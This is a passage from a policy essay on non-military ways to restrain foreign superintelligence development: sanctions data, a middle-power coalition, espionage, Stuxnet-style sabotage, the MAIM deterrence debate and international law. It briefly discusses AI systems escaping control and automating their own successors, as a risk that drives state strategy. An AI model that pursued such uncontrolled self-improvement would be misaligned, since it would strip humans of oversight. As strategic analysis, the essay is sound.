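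Losing a WTO case has few consequences for a large country. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States said it would not comply and appealed to a body that has been unable to hear cases since 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges. Smaller states have more to lose, because stretching the exceptions would weaken the trade rules that protect them from larger states.

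### How often sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues compiled the best-known record of sanctions, and in the Cato Unbound debate he counts 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014. Sanctions succeeded in 76 of them, or 34 percent. By his definition, the sender had to achieve at least part of its aim and the sanctions had to contribute substantially. The rate varies a good deal:

| Kind of episode | Share that succeeded |
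|---|---|
| Modest goals, such as freeing a prisoner, since 1970 | 46% |
| Major military or policy goals, since 1970 | 28% |
| United States acting alone, since 1970 | 20% |
| Target friendly to the sender beforehand | 46% |
| Target hostile beforehand | 18% |
| Target a democracy | 47% |
| Target an autocracy | 27% |

Hufbauer's essay gives a 22 percent success rate for sanctions with major goals, but his count of 15 successes in 53 episodes comes to 28 percent. Successful sanctions took 4.4 years on average. Most of the partial successes against hostile states also involved military force or the threat of it.

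In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) checked an earlier edition of the data, in which Hufbauer's team had claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He concluded that 18 of the 40 were settled by force, 8 had not produced the demanded concession, 6 were not economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, about 4 percent of all cases. Pape argued that sanctions usually fail because people will endure a lot for what they see as the national interest, modern governments find substitutes, and rulers shift the pain onto groups without power.

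Hufbauer's figure counts sanctions that helped, even alongside other pressure, while Pape's counts only those that worked by themselves. Pape's figure is therefore more relevant to a government that has ruled out force. But Pape treats strategic embargoes separately. These deny an adversary critical goods in order to delay its weapons, and they can succeed even if the target never changes its mind. Similarly, withholding inputs to AI may slow a country's laboratories even if it doesn't persuade the government to stop.

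Both counts also leave out most of the cases in which the threat of sanctions was enough. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this omission hides the main effect of American sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes. Since Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat credible, sanctions have deterred states from starting programmes but have not stopped those already under way. States that depended on the United States saw the risk and held back, and only isolated governments went ahead. Miller supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

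The visible record of sanctions can be misleading because it leaves out states that were deterred from starting a weapons program. Suppose 20 states want the bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade or protection and never begin. The other five begin, and sanctions stop one of them. The visible record would show one success in five attempts, although the policy kept 16 of the 20 states from getting the bomb.

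Deterrence of this kind also works only if the target believes it will escape punishment by holding back. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) says that governments often overlook this. *International Economic Sanctions* (2025), a research review, lists a credible promise of relief as one of three conditions for success. The other two are that the sender can bear its own costs and that the target cannot turn to other suppliers.

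### A target that regards AI as vital

Nearly everything that makes sanctions fail applies to China's AI programme. China is an autocracy with a huge economy and poor relations with the countries likely to impose sanctions, the sanctions would seek a major policy change, and the work is already under way. The United States is a democracy with many friends, which favours sanctions, but it is even richer, and it controls the dollar and many of the technologies that other countries would want to use against it.

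Whether sanctions work also depends on how much the target state expects to gain from superintelligence, and how soon. Suppose sanctions cost the state 3 percent of its annual output, and its leaders see a one in ten chance of gaining something worth a full year's output. Their expected gain is 10 percent of a year's output. If they expect superintelligence in two years, holding out costs 6 percent, so they carry on. If they expect it in ten years, holding out costs 30 percent, and they have a reason to stop. On these invented numbers, sanctions become less effective as the danger gets closer.

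*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on treaties, similarly compares the AI industry with the market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned. That market was about $10 billion, and the speaker guesses that the AI industry is some thirty times larger. He also points out that a superintelligence that escapes control, unlike a nuclear weapon, kills its owner as well. Leaders who believed this might give in to much lighter sanctions, just as they would accept a smaller payment.

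Miller's finding suggests that sanctions would be better used to deter countries that have not yet tried to build frontier AI than to force China or the United States to stop. Many countries with money and electricity have not yet tried, and most of them depend on trade. A credible threat could keep them from starting, or from hosting laboratories that leave a country with strict rules. Scher and colleagues give sanctions roughly this role in their draft treaty. But the threat would have to define clearly which activities trigger sanctions, which is harder than for a nuclear programme because every rich country already has AI companies.

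### A coalition of middle powers

Amadori and his co-authors have proposed that countries without frontier AI band together to stop both superpowers. Middle powers such as Britain, Germany, Japan or Brazil cannot win the race, and none of them can stop it alone. Amadori and his co-authors argue that if these countries do nothing, they can only ally with one superpower and hope that it keeps control of its AI and afterwards respects their independence, a gamble the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

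Their agreement would take effect once its members had 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, even if no superpower had joined. The European Union and India together would just pass both thresholds, with about 21 percent of output and 23 percent of people. Without India, the rich democracies would have enough output but far too few people. A coalition that only just met the thresholds would have a smaller economy than the United States, which produces about 26 percent of world output. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have far more leverage over AI than their populations suggest, but the thresholds do not require all of them to join.

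Members would accept inspections and limits on their own AI work, along the lines of the MIRI draft. Towards outsiders they would act in stages:

| What an outsider does | What members do |
|---|---|
| Stays outside the agreement | Restrict exports of AI hardware and software to it and imports of its AI services |
| Begins dangerous AI research | Tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions |
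| Moves on to more dangerous work | Impose a broad embargo, then cut all economic ties |
| Does work so dangerous that members consider it equal to an armed attack | Claim a right of self-defence |

The last stage is military, but in the earlier stages all members would impose each penalty simultaneously, for a breach defined in advance. Outsiders would then know what to expect and could not easily single out one member for retaliation. As the coalition grew, outsiders would lose more by staying out, until a superpower might prefer to join and leave its rival isolated.

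Hufbauer advises senders to impose severe sanctions at once, because slow escalation gives the target time to adapt and rally its people. The *International Economic Sanctions* review reaches a similar conclusion about gradual pressure. One possible reply is that the steps in the coalition plan follow the target's conduct rather than the senders' hesitation. But a superpower that knows the schedule can still stockpile for the next stage.

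A more basic objection is that the United States could persuade members to leave one by one, by offering one government a tariff cut and threatening another. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. About a fifth of the European Union's goods exports to countries outside the bloc go to the United States, and most EU members also rely on American troops. The reward for defecting would be greatest early on, when the coalition is small and each departure hurts it most.

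In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors granted the point and said the first version had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but his main answer was that the plan requires governments that truly believe in the danger. A leader who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone, or at best leave the country at the mercy of an American monopoly, would be hard to tempt with a trade deal.

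Heavy exit penalties would discourage governments from leaving an agreement, but would also make them slower to sign. The belief that AI is an extinction risk is even rarer, since even the leaders who appealed for oversight at the United Nations did not ask for a slowdown. Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what stopping a superpower would take, but says this also makes it impossible to sell, because very different countries would have to risk everything with no way back. He thinks even promoting it damages the cause, because Americans would see it as foreigners trying to regulate their economy behind their backs. He would rather have middle powers prepare for AI misuse and for AI's economic effects.

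Forethought, a research group, has published a plan that requires less sacrifice. Middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment in return for guaranteed access to the best AI, and would threaten to sell to China instead if Washington cut them off. Governments might adopt this plan because it appeals to national interest, but it does little to reduce the risk of extinction because it helps the United States build superintelligence first. Forethought suggests that middle powers could also use their leverage to demand a pause, but thinks Washington might refuse. Carrying out the threat would also speed up China's AI development, and China's new export rules make it a less dependable alternative supplier of AI.

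Amadori and his co-authors accept that their plan depends on timing. They think diplomatic and economic pressure might suffice if enough countries join early. But once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may put up with complete economic isolation for a year or two in the hope of total victory. In that case, one of the co-authors, replying to objections, expects sanctions at best to slow the programme while middle powers prepare military deterrence.

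## Espionage, sabotage and the threat of sabotage

The target state can anticipate sanctions and export controls and plan around them, but a restraining state can also act in secret. It can spy on foreign laboratories, try to turn foreign opinion against AI, or interfere with projects to delay them. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage alone could keep every state from trying to build superintelligence.

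### Spying to learn

Espionage can correct overestimates of a rival as well as underestimates. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, which ended the fear of a missile gap. Good information about a Chinese laboratory might likewise persuade Washington to leave it alone.

Such information is hard to get. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, where security is lax. Leading Chinese companies must assist their government on request, and China has few legal limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese companies publish many models, which partly makes up for the difficulty of spying on them. Even so, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January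 2025.

Governments can easily deny spying, and exposure usually leads only to a protest and a few expelled diplomats, because the other side spies too. The consequences can be much worse when the timing is bad. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris. The summit collapsed, which ended hopes for an early nuclear test ban.

Espionage can also spread the danger, since a spy who can read a laboratory's plans can often copy its methods or models. This helps a government that fears domination by narrowing the rival's lead, but a government that fears extinction does not want a second group to have a dangerous system. It would have to withhold its spies' findings from its own AI companies, even though their engineers may be best able to interpret them. The target state also cannot tell whether an intruder in its networks is spying or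 preparing sabotage.

### Turning foreign opinion against AI

In a covert influence campaign, a government tries to sway foreign citizens while hiding its role, for example by running fake social media accounts or secretly paying campaign groups. It might want voters to press their own government for a slowdown, or residents to block a data centre. Openly warning foreign citizens about superintelligence is ordinary diplomacy.

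In 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that a network of fake accounts promoting China's interests had posed as Texans worried about pollution from a planned rare-earth plant. The plant, which the Australian company Lynas was planning to build, would have competed with Chinese suppliers. A state could use the same tactic to stoke opposition to data centres abroad, but this case is not evidence that any state has, and the question remains open. Residents have their own reasons to object to data centres, such as electricity prices, water use and noise, so protests alone are not evidence of a foreign government's involvement.

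Such a campaign would at best delay a few sites in a democracy, and the developer might build elsewhere. It would achieve very little in China, where the state controls the media and can override local objections. Fake accounts are only moderately deniable, because social media companies look for them and publish what they find.

Exposure of the operation would hurt honest campaigners most, because AI companies could dismiss every domestic critic as a foreign agent, including scientists who knew nothing about it. The government also needs other countries to believe its warnings about extinction, so it would lose more by being caught in a lie than it could gain by delaying a few building permits.

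### What Stuxnet damaged and how long the delay lasted

The best-studied case of a state using software to slow another's technology project is the Stuxnet worm. President George W. Bush disliked both of his options on Iran's nuclear programme, supporting an Israeli air strike or continuing to rely on talks. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), he asked his staff for a third. The American and Israeli operation that followed broke apart centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Managers there blamed the failures on mistakes by their own staff.

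International inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009. By February 2010 Iran had taken about 1,000 of them, between 11 and 12 percent, out of service, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. The link to the Stuxnet worm is an inference. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, pointed out that this model of centrifuge often broke anyway, but that more had broken in a short time than they expected.

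Estimates of the delay differ widely. The journalist David Sanger told Michigan Public (2012) that the American government's internal estimate was 18 months to two years. According to the New York Times (2012), some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because enrichment had recovered and Iran already had enough material for at least five weapons if it enriched it further. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, saw at best a temporary slowdown. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of any impact inconclusive and thought the worm might even have helped Iran.

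They disagree partly because they measure different things. The sceptics look at output, and Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, by the Cato Institute's figures. The officials compared the programme with where they thought it would otherwise have been. A stock can grow tenfold and still be two years behind where it would have been, so the growth does not refute the officials' claim. But nobody can observe how the programme would have gone without the attack, and the officials, who spoke anonymously, had reason to think well of their own operation. Counts of broken machines also leave out some of the harm. Sanger said that the Iranians fired staff and shut down other centrifuges while they looked for the fault.

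Iran began to recover from the Stuxnet worm after discovering it in 2010. It tightened security, ran more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises Barzashka's argument that the worm revealed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed.

The operation did not stay secret either. A programming error let the worm escape from Natanz and spread around the world in the summer of 2010. Sanger reports in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that President Barack Obama stepped up the attacks anyway. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility, so the operation remained formally deniable, though few people doubted who was behind it. Iran built up its own cyber forces. In August 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers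 at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which had played no known part in Stuxnet.

### Whether sabotage can be repeated

Saboteurs struck Natanz again in July 2020, when a fire destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. In April 2021, an explosion there disabled about 5,000 centrifuges. JNS reported an American institute's estimate that this set Iran back by almost two months. Iran responded by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, closer to weapons grade than ever before. The explosion disabled five times as many centrifuges as Stuxnet, but the estimated delay was much shorter. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the institute measured breakout time and the Stuxnet figure covered the whole programme.

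An essay on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center credits covert action with setting back Iran's nuclear program "repeatedly, if briefly", and with convincing the country's leaders that they could not keep secrets. It treats diplomacy and economic pressure as equally necessary. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, which suggests that they no longer thought sabotage was enough.

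Scholars dispute how much cyber operations can achieve in general, and Aanonsen summarises the two sides. Lennart Maschmeyer argues that an attacker must trade speed, intensity and control against one another, so most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to matter much. Jason Healey replies that the effects of repeated operations add up, and that states have so far held back because the stakes were low. A government that expected extinction would not have that reason to hold back.

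Barnett and Scher ask whether saboteurs of AI projects would eventually run out of methods as each side strengthened its defences. The answer greatly affects how much delay sabotage could cause. Suppose the first operation delays the target state by six months, and each later one by half as much as the one before. The total delay then never exceeds a year. If instead defences don't improve and the restraining state causes one six-month setback every year, the target state advances at half speed for as long as the sabotage continues.

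AI is probably closer to the first case. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if something damages the model, which is not possible with a broken centrifuge. The essay adds that in the tabletop crisis simulations its writer had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, much as in Root's model. This slowed projects down, but even physical strikes did not stop them. China could also adopt the resilience measures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend to the United States, which would make repeated sabotage harder still.

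Sabotage also has a drawback with AI that it did not have with uranium. A secretly corrupted model may behave in ways its developers neither intended nor tested for, which is what a government worried about loss of control fears. Developers who suspect foreign sabotage may also blame it for strange behaviour that comes from the model itself. A restraining state that wanted to lower the danger would have to avoid tampering with models and safety research. It could then only delay the surrounding work by causing damage that the target state can repair.

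### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Even if sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it might persuade a state not to begin one. This is the idea behind MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

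A state that discovers a rival's bid for superintelligence will try to disable the project, because its own survival is in danger whether or not the rival can control the system. Everyone may die if the rival loses control, and a rival that keeps control may be able to dominate everyone else. The rival can foresee the sabotage and has little reason to spend a fortune on something that others will wreck, so it holds back, as does every other state in the same position.

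Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors with no people involved. Even if this made research only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they expect developers who attempted it at full speed to lose control. Their ladder of responses starts with spying and ends close to war. The last column applies the definition of non-military measures used so far:

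| Step | What the sabotaging state does | Non-military? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the developer's staff, messages and sites | Yes |
| Covert sabotage | Steals models or secretly degrades the work | Only just, if it destroys nothing |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centres or their power supply | Doubtful; no, if it does as much harm as a bomb |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or power plants | No |
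| Broader hostilities | Attacks many sites or threatens targets unrelated to AI | No |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. But the threat of such attacks is much of what makes the milder steps effective, and a government that has ruled out force cannot make that threat.

They also claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone has adopted it as policy. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and saboteurs could interfere during construction. On this view, states need no treaty and only have to recognise their situation. To keep that situation stable, they say, governments should tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish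 frontier projects from everyday AI services. Governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

Developers have not behaved as if they expected sabotage. Companies such as Anthropic have sped up and handed more of their research to AI. Defenders of MAIM can answer that no laboratory has yet handed all of its research to AI, but a deterrent that takes effect only at that point leaves little time to respond if it fails.

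### The Threat of Sabotage scenario

Barnett and Scher describe nearly the same arrangement, which they call Threat of Sabotage, but treat it as one possible future and are unsure it would be stable. They name three conditions: states must be able to see enough of each other's AI work, they must be able to sabotage it, and the breakout time must be long enough for them to notice a violation and respond.

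Governments could improve all three. The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed reconnaissance planes over one another's territory, and an AI agreement could allow similar monitoring. States could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, or by deleting models that can automate AI research, though outsiders would struggle to confirm that no copies of the models remained. With enough of these changes, the standoff would come close to the worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher prefer.

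For sabotage to remain possible, laboratories need security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. A company can't easily choose which intruders its defences will stop. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under this scenario and low under a coordinated halt.

They also note that even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither sought dominance, both might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Neither would then feel threatened enough to sabotage the other, and the two countries could lose control of AI while at peace.

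### Critics of MAIM and the reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the main criticisms of MAIM that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his organisation funds. A month earlier, the magazine had published the fullest argument that states cannot see one another's AI work well enough for MAIM to function.

That argument in AI Frontiers is that new algorithms are hard to see from outside, breakthroughs may come faster than spies can report them, and there are many companies and sites to watch. A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. To illustrate the second mistake with invented numbers, suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids, and that intelligence services correctly flag 80 percent of those and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest.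 They would flag 40 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about 70 percent of the alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because frightened states will lash out. They say MAIM at least gives those states a reason to accept inspections. They are right that the fear would exist without the doctrine, but a state that has promised to respond to dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a false alarm than one that has not. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

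The dispute over red lines is about whether any single moment would justify sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect a country to approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that fully automated research is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a foreign government could hardly monitor how close a laboratory was to it. MIRI also finds the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry it out.

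Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. If warnings fail, a mild act of sabotage can show the rival that it has gone too far.

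The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is a sudden event that everyone recognises as hostile, while the share of research done by AI rises gradually inside companies that also sell ordinary products. A deliberately vague red line might make a cautious government slow down early, but a confident one would probably keep going and treat each month without sabotage as permission to continue.

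Nuclear deterrence had advantages that MAIM lacks. Wildeford and Delaney list seven, including that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, that the victim knows who launched it, and that enough weapons survive to strike back. Sabotage may fail, and its victim may not know whom to blame. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it makes striking first the policy, while peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

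Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but say it does not matter. They argue that MAIM works by prevention rather than retaliation, so it does not require a surviving arsenal. It does not require attribution either, because a developer that expects its project to fail is deterred no matter who would cause the failure.

This reply raises another problem, because a state that obeys the threat loses its project for certain, while one that defies it loses the project only if the sabotage works. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state's leaders and sabotage succeeds nine times in ten. Pressing on is still worth 10 on average, so they will stop only if the attempt itself would bring losses greater than 10. Three researchers at RAND made this objection without the numbers. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state that carries on, because the state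 must spend money on protection, has a reason to choose less provocative methods, and shows others what it intends by refusing to negotiate. These benefits are real, but they only slow a race, which is much less than the stalemate predicted in the original paper.

### How likely threats are to delay anything

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, broke the argument into three claims and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging:

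- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a 25 percent chance that threats and attacks of this kind delay American development by six months or more. Delaney gives reasons why each number could be higher or lower. For example, China probably watches American AI closely, but many influential people there doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. China has strong reasons to distrust American promises, but also to fear American retaliation.

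The result changes in proportion to each factor. This table changes one at a time and leaves the others at Delaney's values:

| Claim that changes | If it falls to 30% | Delaney's value | If it rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power | 11% | 25% | 32% |
| China's attacks cost at least six months | 13% | 25% | 38% |
| The United States backs down | 13% | 25% | 38% |

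Even near-certainty about one claim leaves the total well below half. If all three were 80 percent likely, the total would be 51 percent.

Delaney's definitions can also be read another way. The second claim already includes a six-month delay, whatever the United States does next, so the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The chance that the United States also gives in is 25 percent. The remaining 17 percent covers cases in which the attacks cause the delay but the United States does not give in, and some of those could end in war.

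The figure is too high for a government that rules out force, because Delaney's list of possible attacks includes missile strikes and nuclear explosions as well as cyberattacks. If hidden interference and cyberattacks alone had a 30 percent chance of causing a six-month delay, the total would be about 13 percent. The estimate is also about a trailing state holding back a leader that it fears, so it does not transfer directly to an American attempt to restrain China, which would need its own three numbers.

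### What the law says about covert interference

International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, but sabotage is harder to defend. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion on matters another state is entitled to decide for itself. These include economic and technology policy, so secretly crippling a country's laboratories to make it give up superintelligence would probably break this rule of non-intervention. Open persuasion would not break the rule because it isn't coercive, but lawyers disagree about whether covert campaigns built on lies would.

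Governments also disagree about sovereignty. France holds that a cyber intrusion with effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty even if it coerces no one. Britain has said since 2018 that international law has no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations, so it could consider a small act of interference permissible when France would consider it illegal. Destroying equipment is more serious under either view. The Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of cyber warfare written at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre, records its experts' agreement that Stuxnet was a use of force. On that view, a strictly non-military policy would rule out sabotage like Stuxnet, the best-known precedent.

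A state may answer another's illegal act with a proportionate measure that would otherwise be illegal, provided it does not use force. But no treaty forbids building superintelligence, so a country that does so has not obviously broken the law. The restraining state could invoke a country's duty not to let activities on its territory seriously harm other countries, which arbitrators applied to fumes from a Canadian smelter in 1941. It would have to stretch that duty to cover possible future harm. A treaty such as the MIRI draft would give its members a stronger legal case, but only against one another, since other countries would not have accepted its limits.

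Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as self-defence and argue that a state could regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Current law does not support them, because it permits self-defence only against an armed attack or, in a wider reading that many governments accept, an imminent one. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which Israel said was meant to prevent a nuclear attack.

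The plea of necessity fits the extinction argument better because it does not depend on anyone's hostile intent. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the world as a whole. A state cannot use the plea to excuse aggression, or if it helped to create the danger.

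Hungary pleaded necessity in the 1990s to justify abandoning a dam project with Czechoslovakia, which it expected to harm rivers and drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest and that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain enough. Hungary lost because the harm was too uncertain, it had other ways to respond, and it had helped bring about the situation.

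Human survival is plainly an essential interest, and no danger is graver than extinction. The other conditions are harder to meet. A 10 or even 20 percent chance of extinction is far from the certainty the court asked for, and a government that has not yet offered a treaty or mutual limits can hardly call sabotage the only way to prevent it. A state whose own companies are building frontier AI has also helped to create the danger. A state would have a serious case for mild interference if it had stopped its own development, tried negotiation and had strong evidence that a foreign laboratory was about to lose control of a superintelligence. To plead necessity, however, it would have to admit the operation, and most governments choose covert action to avoid such an admission.

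## How non-military restraint leads to conflict, and how to limit it

A state that restrains another without using force cannot guarantee that the target state won't use force in response. A government that loses its chip supply, finds saboteurs in its laboratories or expects a rival to become overwhelmingly powerful may decide that fighting now is better than waiting. Scholars of international relations have identified several ways that two states can end up at war even when both would prefer peace, and most of them apply to a campaign against foreign AI development.

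### Guessing at motives

The target state has to infer the restraining state's motive from its conduct, and a state that fears extinction acts much like one that seeks dominance. As an invented example, suppose the target's leaders see a 70 percent chance that the restraining state seeks dominance and a 30 percent chance that it fears extinction. They think a state seeking dominance would deny its rival chips 90 percent of the time, and a state fearing extinction would do so 60 percent of the time. If the restraining state cuts off chips, they should raise their estimate of dominance from 70 to 78 percent. Suppose it pauses its own laboratories instead, which they think a state seeking dominance would do 5 percent of the time and a state fearing extinction 50 percent of the time. Their estimate should then fall from 70 to 19 percent. Such estimates decide the outcome of a trust dilemma, where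 each side holds back only if it expects the other to.

The history of American policy makes the guess harder. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how people who had studied existential risk, such as Jason Matheny, moved into influential positions in Washington. After ChatGPT's release, some senior officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to keep China from getting there first. A Chinese analyst studying the origins of the chip controls would therefore find both sincere worry about AI and a plan for supremacy, sometimes in the same offices.

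Foreign governments may also treat a company's work as the work of its home government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. These writers regarded the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A president's speech may therefore do little to reassure other governments if an American laboratory announces a record-breaking model the same week.

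Some Chinese scholars share the concern about safety. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, argues that the worst AI risks cross borders and that the two governments should discuss them. But someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still suspect that the country warning about it wants to keep the technology for itself.

### Running out of time

A state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight now, even if it would prefer not to fight at all. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview about Nicholas Mulder's history of sanctions, uses the term "temporal claustrophobia" for this sense that time is running out. Effective sanctions and embargoes can produce it, because the more they weaken the target, the less it can expect to gain by holding out and the more attractive it becomes to gamble on an early war.

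A chip embargo could push an AI power toward conflict if it believes superintelligence is close. Its leaders would see their own progress slow while the restraining state's laboratories carried on, and they might conclude that they had one or two years left to act.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

War destroys wealth, so there should nearly always be a peaceful bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that one reason states fail to reach such a bargain is that a state whose power is growing cannot commit to honouring it later. Robert Powell developed the point in 2006.

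Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for five years. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, in which each would lose 50. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 500 − 50 = 200 to each side. An equal peaceful split would give each of them 250, so both prefer peace. But if one of them will be unbeatable from next year on, it can hand over at most 100 this year, and after that it has no need to share. The declining state can expect 200 from war and only 100 from peace, so it fights. The rising state would promise to keep sharing, but nobody could enforce the promise.

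Restraint can put the target state in the position of a declining state. If the target stops its AI programme in return for a share of the benefits, most of that share will be due after it has lost the power to demand it. The restraining state similarly worries that the target will break its promise and resume work once the controls are gone.

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why AI makes such promises especially hard to believe. First, a penalty that would deter a state today may look trivial compared with what it could gain from a decisive strategic advantage, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had that advantage. Second, the president who makes a promise may leave office before it matters, or may develop new ambitions once dominance is within reach.

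They add that real governments are uncertain, which makes reassurance easier. A rival has most to fear if three things are true: a decisive advantage is possible, the United States is about to get one, and it would use that advantage to destroy other states' independence. If the rival's leaders think the first has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each of the others has a 50 percent chance if those before it are true, then they see a 12.5 percent chance that all three are true. If credible restraint cut the probability of the third to 20 percent, the overall chance would fall to 5 percent, which might be low enough to keep them from attacking.

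### Retaliation and hidden damage

Governments tend to see their own measures as responses and the other side's as attacks. Beijing saw China's mineral controls as retaliation, while Washington saw them as coercion. Even a government that wants only to match the harm it has suffered will escalate if it overestimates that harm. If each side overestimates by a quarter, the eighth retaliation will do about six times the original harm.

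Secret measures could lead both sides in a confrontation to expect to win, which Fearon's 1995 article gives as another route to war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its computer systems. The state would then overestimate its chances, while the rival relied on an advantage it could not reveal without losing it. A restraining state with hidden access to foreign data centres is therefore in a dangerous position in any crisis, even one unrelated to AI.

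### The oil embargo on Japan

Before the Second World War, Japan depended on the United States for most of its oil. It had been fighting in China since July 1937, and its army wanted to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) so that no foreign power could cut it off. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, gives the sequence of events in 1941:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
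| 2 July | Japan's leaders decide to expand into Indochina and Thailand, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States |
| 25 July | Japanese troops move into southern Indochina |
| 26 July | President Franklin Roosevelt freezes Japanese assets, against the advice of his chief of naval operations |
| 6 August | Japan's prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, proposes a meeting with Roosevelt |
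| 17 August | Washington replies that the two countries must settle their disputes first |
| October | Konoye resigns |
| 1 December | Japan decides on war |

The attack on Pearl Harbor came on 7 December, 134 days after the freeze.

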